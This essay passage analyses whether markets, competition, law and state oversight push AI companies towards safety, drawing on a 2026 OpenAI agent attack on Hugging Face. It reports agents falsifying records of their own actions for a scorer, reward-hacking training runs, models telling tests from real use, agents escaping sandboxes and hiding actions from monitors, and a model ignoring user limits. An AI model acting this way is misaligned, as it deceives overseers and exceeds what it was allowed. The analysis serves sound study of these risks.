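The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. At a revenue of $50bn a year, OpenAI takes in that much in just over four minutes. The court could count the violations differently and reach a much larger sum, and an order restricting OpenAI's testing might cost it far more than the penalties.

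### What the revenue figures can show

PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, the months around the attack, to $10bn.

The company's annualised revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, is less certain. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 29 September, citing unnamed sources, that it was approaching $70bn. Nine days later Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50bn. Gupta cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was still about $50bn at the end of November, and that OpenAI had missed its own forecast for the quarter.

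Neither the growth nor the later standstill shows whether customers cared about the Hugging Face attack. Revenue might have grown faster without it. Some business customers may have wanted to leave but been bound by contracts, and others may have stayed because they expected rivals' agents to be no safer. OpenAI was also releasing new models, which could have attracted more customers than the attack drove away.

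The standstill has other possible causes. OpenAI mistakenly undercharged many users for its new models in November, and it faced strong competition from Anthropic, whose revenue reached $17bn in the third quarter. The figures show only that too few customers left to stop OpenAI growing that summer. Learning more would require asking the customers who left, or comparing similar customers who did and didn't know about the attack.

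### The case that safety sells

Some people expect the market to handle even the more serious dangers of AI. The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI will probably improve gradually, with many companies competing and none getting very far ahead. On this view, a company whose AI cheated its customers would lose them to a rival, and one whose AI injured other people could face lawsuits, as in other industries. Small failures would also teach everyone what to fix before larger ones became possible.

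Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, expected pressure for safety to come more from the public than from customers. In his 2023 essay *Want to Win the AGI Race? Solve Alignment*, he argued that society cares a great deal about safety and might not let companies use very powerful AI that they couldn't control. A company that solved alignment, the problem of making an AI do what its makers intend, could then sell its product while its rivals could not.

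Both arguments have some merit. Buyers prefer a model that follows instructions, and a business will hesitate to give its accounts to an agent that might empty them. But both arguments depend largely on what happens when a company tries to sell or widely deploy its AI. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. No customer could refuse to buy it, and a rule about which models may go on sale would not have stopped the test. If companies do more of their own work with unreleased models, customers will be able to influence less of the danger.

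Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes a different objection in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on his website Cold Takes. He imagines a company whose early models give customers false or offensive answers. The company penalises this behaviour in training, and the complaints stop. People celebrate because they think the market has solved the problem, but the training has removed only the misbehaviour that somebody could see.

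Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times a month and the company catches 90 of these cases. The company then trains the model until it catches none. If the model has stopped all 90, only the 10 hidden cases remain. But if it has stopped half of them and learned to hide the other half, 55 hidden cases remain. Either way, the company records a fall from 90 to zero, and its customers see the same fall.

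A model that loses points for stealing money might learn not to steal, or it might learn to steal only when it is unlikely to be caught. Karnofsky compares the second case to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he hid his drug use so well. Engineers can't reliably tell which lesson a model has learned by examining it, because they don't understand most of what goes on inside it.

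Recent evidence gives this worry some support. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Agents at OpenAI looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it checked. OpenAI also discovered that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, because the company's monitoring missed much of it at the time.

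The optimists can reply that hidden faults cost customers money too. A drug company that buys faked research results will eventually waste a lot of money on a useless drug, so it should be willing to pay for tools that expose the fakes. After the attack, OpenAI promised to use much more computing power to monitor its agents' written reasoning, and some of that work will make its products more reliable. The agents were also caught, which fits Hanson's expectation that small failures will come first.

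This reply works well for faults that surface from time to time while the damage is still limited. It is weaker against Karnofsky's main worry, that very capable AI systems will behave well until they are too strong to stop. The disagreement depends largely on whether dangerous systems will show that they are dangerous early on. The agents of 2026 did, but they were clumsy in some ways, and their successors may be more careful.

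### When the model does as it is told

Even perfect training would leave the danger Nielsen considers most important. An "entirely obedient" but extraordinarily powerful AI could do great damage for a bad master, and Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. Such a customer would not complain about the product, just as someone planning an epidemic would be happy with a DNA company that sent him what he ordered.

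AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, partly because journalists and governments would be furious if they didn't. But outsiders can undo these safeguards once they can download the model, as with the biological model Evo 2. Nielsen cites an experiment in which a group led by Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars to make a public language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

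He also doubts that companies will accept responsibility for the consequences of their discoveries. A company will take credit for a drug that its AI helped to design. If someone else builds on the same know-how and uses another company's model to design a weapon, the first company will probably deny responsibility, and a court would find it hard to disagree. Tracing the harm to one company may be impossible when the harm comes from the progress of a whole field.

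For this reason, Nielsen thinks successful alignment work can add to the danger. It makes AI more useful, which brings in more customers and money and speeds up the discovery of new capabilities, including destructive ones. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, thinks this method made less difference, because companies would have found other ways to build useful chatbots fairly soon. He may be right about the method, but it doesn't follow that making AI more useful is harmless.

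A better reply is that defenders can use the same capabilities. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and then to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would normally have taken people days. Companies will pay for such defences because they are protecting themselves. Nielsen answers that protecting a whole society often requires new institutions, which develop much more slowly than technology, and that the market provides less incentive to fund them. Even the tools that sell won't protect everyone equally. Hugging Face had skilled engineers and its own computers to run a powerful model on, while a small hospital with neither would probably have needed much longer to find out what had happened.

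## What competition does to a company that holds back

A company that spends longer testing an AI model pays for the tests and may also lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. DNA suppliers can likewise lose customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. The cost of caution therefore depends partly on what competitors do.

### Two companies and one decision

Suppose two companies are about to release competing AI systems. Each must decide, before it knows what the other has done, whether to test its system fully or skip some tests and release early. Their profits are:

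| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | $10bn each | Company $4bn, rival $14bn |
| **Company skips** | Company $14bn, rival $4bn | $7bn each |

A company earns $4bn more by skipping testing if its rival tests, and $3bn more if its rival skips too. Skipping is more profitable either way, so both companies skip and earn $7bn each, although they would have earned $10bn each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when neither company is reckless and both wish that everyone tested. The figures exclude any harm that an untested system does to the public.

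A penalty of more than $4bn reverses the result if it is sure to be imposed. With a fine of $5bn, a company that skips testing earns $9bn if its rival tests and $2bn if its rival skips. In either case it would earn more by testing. Both companies therefore test, neither pays the fine, and each earns $3bn more than it would have without the rule. So a company can have a selfish reason to ask for a law under which it could be fined.

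A smaller fine, such as $3.5bn, may not be enough, because a company still does better by skipping the tests if it expects its rival to test. If regulators catch only half of the companies that skip, the fine has to exceed $8bn, and a company that doesn't have $8bn may ignore the part it couldn't pay.

Companies usually compete more than once, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company tests until its rival skips testing, then never tests again. A company that skips now gains $4bn but loses $3bn in every later round. If the chance of another round is always above four in seven, or about 57%, the expected future losses outweigh the gain. This cooperation requires that each company can see whether the other tested, and that no single round decides the whole contest. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once.

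### A race with one winner

Some people expect that the first company to build a very powerful AI will gain an enormous advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to analyse a race for such an advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

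Cutting corners can easily win the race if μ is small, but it gains a team little if μ is large, because differences in skill then mostly decide the outcome.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

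s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity mean less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 4 and e is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
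| Two teams | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak will cut its precautions to have any chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions.

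Adding more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Less enmity always reduces the risk. For five teams that know every team's capability, halving e cuts it from 45% to 27%.

A disaster in this race harms everyone, including the winner, yet the teams still take risks. This weakens the hope that the owners of AI companies will be careful because a disaster would kill them too. An owner who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe may accept a considerable risk of catastrophe to stop the rival from winning.

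The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of μ and e. The race model also has a single finishing line, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came from an AI model that OpenAI was still testing. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that later entrants to a market often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If the same is true of AI, companies have less reason to race.

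### When cooperation pays

Askell and colleagues set out when a company should cooperate, which here means testing fully. If p is the chance it gives to its rival testing, it should test when:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is what a company earns if both companies test, b if it tests alone, c if it alone skips testing, and d if both skip. Cooperation becomes more attractive if the companies trust each other more, gain more from testing together, lose less by testing alone, gain less by skipping alone, or suffer more when both skip.

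Trust isn't enough in the two-company example, because a company earns $3bn more by skipping tests if its rival skips them too, and $4bn more if its rival tests. But suppose many buyers refuse to use an untested system, so that a company earns $9bn by skipping alone instead of $14bn. It should then test if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will. If a company that tests alone also earns $6bn instead of $4bn, perhaps because careful customers stay with it, the threshold falls to 50%. Market feedback can therefore make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

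Drug companies also want to release products quickly. According to Askell and colleagues, they don't race each other to sell untested medicines because regulation, lawsuits and customers have already made selling unsafe drugs expensive. Industries can also police themselves, with mixed results. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator can punish nuclear companies that don't cooperate.

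Openness helps if it shows that a company is keeping its side of the bargain. In the race model, the danger increases when companies know about their rivals' capabilities, which is different from knowing that a rival has done its safety tests. An inspector could in principle confirm the tests without revealing how strong the rival's next model will be.

### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have known about this problem for years. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI (roughly, AI as capable as people at most kinds of work) before OpenAI did. Keeping that promise would have ended the race when two teams were close together near the finish, which is the most dangerous point in the race model.

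Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts, because a leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

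Some promises to slow down now depend on what rivals do. Lawfare, a website about law and security, quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A company risks little by making this promise, because it has to act only if its rivals do too. But no company will pause if they all make the same promise and wait for another to start.

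### The pauses of 2026

Despite these incentives, AI companies did hold back several times in the second half of 2026.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. That month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set.

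The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to let teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some used previously unknown software flaws to get out, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

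Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra didn't keep OpenAI out of the market for long, since it had launched GPT-6.2 by about the end of November.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's security and alignment first, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. But smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time.

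Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's announcement, says that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that paused therefore could not count on its rivals to wait, though the releases don't show that Google skipped any tests. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a group's finding that Anthropic itself was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Even with a six-week delay, the company may therefore have been moving much faster than it used to.

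Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September used up about an eighth of it, and Anthropic's six-week delay used up nearly half. OpenAI's pause was therefore a weak test of the theory. Anthropic's delay was a stronger test, though still far short of the open-ended pause that the company had once promised.

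### Conscience, fear or prudence

Ordinary commercial prudence may explain these pauses. Business customers don't want an agent that ignores its limits, and they would probably have noticed that GPT-6.1 Astra did. OpenAI also had a strong interest in controlling agents that could break into its own systems. Even Anthropic's delay gave the company time to guard a valuable asset, its next model, against theft.

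Fear of regulation may also have influenced OpenAI, but it is a poor explanation of what Anthropic did in November. Askell and colleagues mention that industries sometimes regulate themselves to stop the government from doing it, and OpenAI had reason to worry about courts and state governments after Hugging Face. The federal government, however, wasn't threatening to slow anyone down. President Trump rejected the idea, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and eleven weeks of public debate had produced no new law when Anthropic announced its delay. Both companies were also asking for federal rules.

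The people who run these companies may simply believe that their technology is dangerous. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think the companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Sceptics reply that dramatic warnings are good advertising, and that Amodei began calling for a slowdown shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after the shares began trading, so the announcement can't have helped sell them.

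Conscience and profit are also hard to separate, because a company may lose employees if it disregards their consciences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic uses this. Many people join because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This market feedback comes from employees instead of customers, and it works only for dangers that talented engineers know and care about. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic still has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it encourages its rivals to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully.

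Commercial prudence is enough to explain OpenAI's pauses, since each followed a failure that threatened its products or its own systems. Conscience probably played a larger part in Anthropic's delay, because no incident forced it and at least one major rival was releasing new models at the time. But Anthropic had just raised $81.3bn, which made the delay easier to afford, and a struggling company with the same beliefs might have gone ahead.

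### Amodei's request

On 12 September, Amodei had asked for a joint slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and might soon advance faster than people could learn to control it. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

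He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. They matter to the two-company game because they could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their promises. But thezvi says the companies have not given the evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

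Rivals welcomed the proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research probably wouldn't slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

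In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law that, according to Ya Libnan, would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, also said the industry needed regulation.

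According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already delays its own new frontier models by 14 days, with an exception for safety research. That is at most a quarter of the delay that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. This difference is what one would expect from the two-company game, because a company that believes in caution will accept some delay alone but much more if its rivals have to wait too.

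### Who would gain from a slowdown

Many people suspected that Amodei was trying to protect Anthropic from competition. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that a company that already employs evaluators gains an advantage if the government forces its rivals to pay for them too. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, similarly objected that large companies could absorb the November plan's fixed compliance costs, but businesses with many small, specialised models could not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition creates dangers but notes that Anthropic was winning when it asked everyone to slow down.

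The critics are right that the proposal could benefit Anthropic, but that doesn't show it is wrong. In the two-company game, a good rule makes both companies richer. A rule's design matters more than the motives of the people who ask for it. A post kept by The Code/X Archive defends Anthropic on these grounds. It says the company supported a California law that exempts businesses with less than $500m in revenue, and prefers rules that slow only the very best models while others catch up.

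Such a rule would be hard to describe as protection for the leaders, but the race model suggests that it could be dangerous. If the leaders slow down while others catch up, the gap shrinks, and a small gap makes a leader cut its precautions. The rule would have to bind the followers too once they neared the frontier, and be strict enough that a narrow lead no longer tempted anyone to skip tests.

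### What competition law allows

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem, because American competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. In the two-company game, both companies earn more when they hold back together, as members of a cartel do. Their extra profit might come from avoiding accidents, but it might also come from making customers wait longer and pay more.

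*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or delay innovation, which may violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. Another law protects some joint research and production, but the firm thinks that law would only partly cover a joint slowdown.

Sharing information about dangers carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the two federal competition authorities, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* presents this as a useful precedent for AI companies that want to warn each other about faults. But the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether they may agree on how quickly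 to develop a model, how capable to make it or when to release it.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The narrow waiver is easier to grant but may be unnecessary. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

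Officials were mostly unenthusiastic. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said people should be deeply suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption from competition law. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's competition division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety, and he invited the companies to discuss their concerns with him. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose structured talks on safety instead.

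However, Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even a risk of prosecution may deter companies from cooperation that would benefit everyone. A cautious lawyer may advise a company not to join a useful project just because its legality is uncertain. Companies can reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop customers from suing.

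About a week after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The consumers would have to prove that the companies made a deal, and publicly agreeing with a rival's essay isn't the same as making one. Even so, the lawsuit gives companies a reason to say less about their plans, which makes it harder for each to trust that the others will hold back.

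Competition law doesn't stop a company from pausing on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. It also wouldn't stop Congress from imposing the same waiting period on every company, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. In early December 2026 Congress had not done so, and the only joint commitment was the voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House in September.

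## Military and state programmes, which have no customers to lose

A careful company can lose out to its competitors, but customers can also punish a careless one by buying elsewhere. A military laboratory has no customers, so it doesn't face that pressure. Nielsen's *Which Future?* opens with an example, the 1954 US test of a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert added to the blast. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

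The mistake resembles de Havilland's, since both groups of engineers were highly skilled and missed something that nobody yet understood. The Naples crash grounded the Comet and cost its maker years of sales, but the Americans set off the next bomb in the series less than four weeks after Castle Bravo, and it too exploded with far more force than they had predicted. The United States later paid Japan $2m, partly for the crew of a fishing boat caught in the fallout, one of whom had died. It called this a goodwill payment and accepted no legal liability.

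### Asking the five questions of a government

The people a state programme harms are usually its own soldiers and workers, its neighbours, or foreigners, none of whom bought anything from it. Taxpayers pay for the programme, but they can't move their money to a safer one.

Secrecy can hide even an immediate harm, and it can stop victims from tracing the cause. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it contained military secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. A daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and revealed nothing important about the secret equipment.

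A government can nearly always pay damages, so the judgment-proof problem rarely arises. The safeguard that costs $50m a year prevents an average of $900m of harm, so a government that expected to pay for only 6% of that harm would still save money by buying it. But the officials who decide whether to buy it don't bear the cost of a disaster. When someone wins damages from a US federal agency, the money usually comes from a general Treasury fund, not the agency's budget.

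Governments have other reasons to be careful. They don't want to kill their own soldiers, and ministers and generals can lose their jobs over a scandal. But voters can't punish an accident they never hear about, and the people who know most about it may have the most reason to hide it.

### What the courts won't hear

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the American government without its consent. Congress consented broadly in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue when a federal employee's carelessness injures them. The Act has several exceptions, including injuries abroad, combat in wartime, and decisions that call for an official's judgement about policy. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't allow strict liability, so a victim must prove that somebody was careless, however dangerous the activity was.

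The exception for policy decisions is broad. In 1947 fertiliser made under a government programme caught fire on a ship in Texas City and exploded, killing nearly 600 people. The victims argued that officials had been careless about how it was made and shipped, but the Supreme Court rejected their claims because the officials were exercising judgement about how to run the programme. In 1987 an appeals court applied the same exception to reject claims from people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada, although a trial judge had found that fallout caused some of their cancers. Congress eventually compensated victims of both, but a payment that legislators might approve years later gives a programme's managers little reason to take care.

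American soldiers have less right than civilians to sue their government for injuries. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that they can't sue over injuries connected with their service. In one of the cases covered by the ruling, an army surgeon had left a 30-inch towel inside a soldier's abdomen. In 1987 the Court applied the rule to a sergeant who had secretly been given LSD by the Army in 1958 to study its effects. A 2019 law lets soldiers claim for malpractice in military hospitals, but the Defense Department decides those claims itself.

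Supporters of the Feres rule say that lawsuits would undermine discipline and that injured soldiers already receive medical care and a pension. Those benefits may be fair compensation, but they do little to make commanders more careful, because a commander's budget doesn't shrink when their carelessness adds to the pension bill.

Companies that build equipment for the government can share some of its protection from lawsuits. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and the co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His family argued that he couldn't escape because the hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any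 dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The Court reasoned that contractors would otherwise raise their prices to cover lawsuits, so the government would pay anyway. It added the duty to warn because contractors might otherwise keep quiet about faults. But the duty covers only dangers the contractor actually knows about, so a company can avoid having to report faults by not looking for them. Much the same incentive discouraged nanomaterial companies from testing their products.

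These rules matter for automated weapons. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with a computerised air-defence system called Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A federal appeals court barred relatives' claims against both the government and the companies that had built the system, because the ship had been in combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8m, again without admitting liability.

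### Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly a state can behave when no outside body can hold it to account. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, and a country that suspected another of cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

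The Soviet government expanded its programme after signing. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, partly to apply the new techniques of genetic engineering to weapons. Estimates put the whole programme's peak workforce as high as about 60,000 people. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and later defected to the United States, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

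On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to Alibek, who heard the story second-hand, a worker removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but nobody recorded the removal in the official log, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Many civilian factories use checklists to prevent this kind of mistake.

At least 66 people died. The spores drifted south over a ceramics factory and the edge of the city, and a different wind could have carried them over far more people. The local doctors didn't know what they were treating until a pathologist, Faina Abramova, recognised anthrax during an autopsy about a week later. If the army had told the doctors immediately, they could have given antibiotics sooner.

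Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and in 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to present the official explanation. Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

The truth emerged only as the Soviet Union collapsed. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, admitted that the military had caused it. Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson led a team that interviewed survivors and families and mapped where each victim had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory,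 and animals had died along the same line in villages further out. The team published its results in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the release.

The Soviet military responded to the accident by moving anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, a remote town in Kazakhstan, where Alibek oversaw a much larger plant. The move made another release less dangerous to a big city, but nobody used the accident to question whether the programme should exist, because hardly anybody was in a position to do so.

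### The navy's reactors

The strongest evidence that a government can handle dangerous technology safely comes from the US Navy, which has run nuclear reactors at sea since the submarine Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. By the Navy's own count, its reactors have operated for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without an accident that harmed people or the environment.

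That impressive record is only limited evidence that naval reactors are safer than civilian ones. Five civilian power reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one every 4,000. At that rate, the Navy would still have had about a 17% chance of getting through 7,000 reactor-years without a meltdown.

Comparisons with other military reactors are more informative. In 1961 a coolant failure on the Soviet submarine K-19 killed eight of the crew within weeks. In 1985 a reactor explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed ten men. The design of SL-1, a small experimental US Army reactor in Idaho, allowed a single control rod to start it. In January 1961 an operator lifted that rod too far, and the power surge killed all three men on duty. Neither the US Navy nor these other programmes had customers, so the market can't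 explain why the Navy did better.

Much of the explanation is the organisation that Admiral Hyman Rickover ran for three decades. He held one post in the Navy and another in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so an admiral who wanted to move faster couldn't simply overrule him. His office, Naval Reactors, controlled the technology from design to disposal, so it couldn't blame a failure on anyone else. Rickover personally interviewed the officers who applied to join. Those he accepted spent about six months in the classroom and another six training on a working reactor. Inspectors regularly examined every ship's crew and could stop a ship from operating its reactor if the crew failed. Rickover's own representatives in the shipyards reported directly to him.

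This arrangement continued after he left. An executive order of 1982 gave his successors eight-year terms, much longer than most military postings, so a director is likely to still be in office when his own shortcuts cause trouble. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia compared NASA with Naval Reactors and admired how managers at Naval Reactors sought out bad news and minority opinions. It noted that the office had taught more than 5,000 people about the mistakes behind the earlier Challenger disaster, even though that accident did not involve reactors.

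The Navy has also learned from its own disasters. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 men on board, probably after a pipe burst and the reactor shut down. Within months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that requires records and inspections for every part that keeps water out or helps a submarine surface. The managers responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a technical requirement by themselves, because separate offices set the standards and check the work. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which had never completed SUBSAFE certification.

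Naval Reactors had some advantages that other state programmes lack. Its crews live a few steps from the reactor, so carelessness would first harm the people running it. The Navy also had something like customers, because American warships need permission to enter foreign harbours, and a serious reactor accident could have closed many of those harbours to them.

### Bombs that had to work

The same government handled its nuclear weapons less well. In 1981 the Defense Department published a list of 32 serious accidents involving them between 1950 and 1980, about one a year. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps needed to explode. In a 1969 report, a government engineer concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public learned of the report only in 2013.

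In 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the countryside. Two years later a bomber carrying four more hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland. The accidents led the Air Force to stop flying routine patrols with nuclear weapons on board, but only after the Greenland crash.

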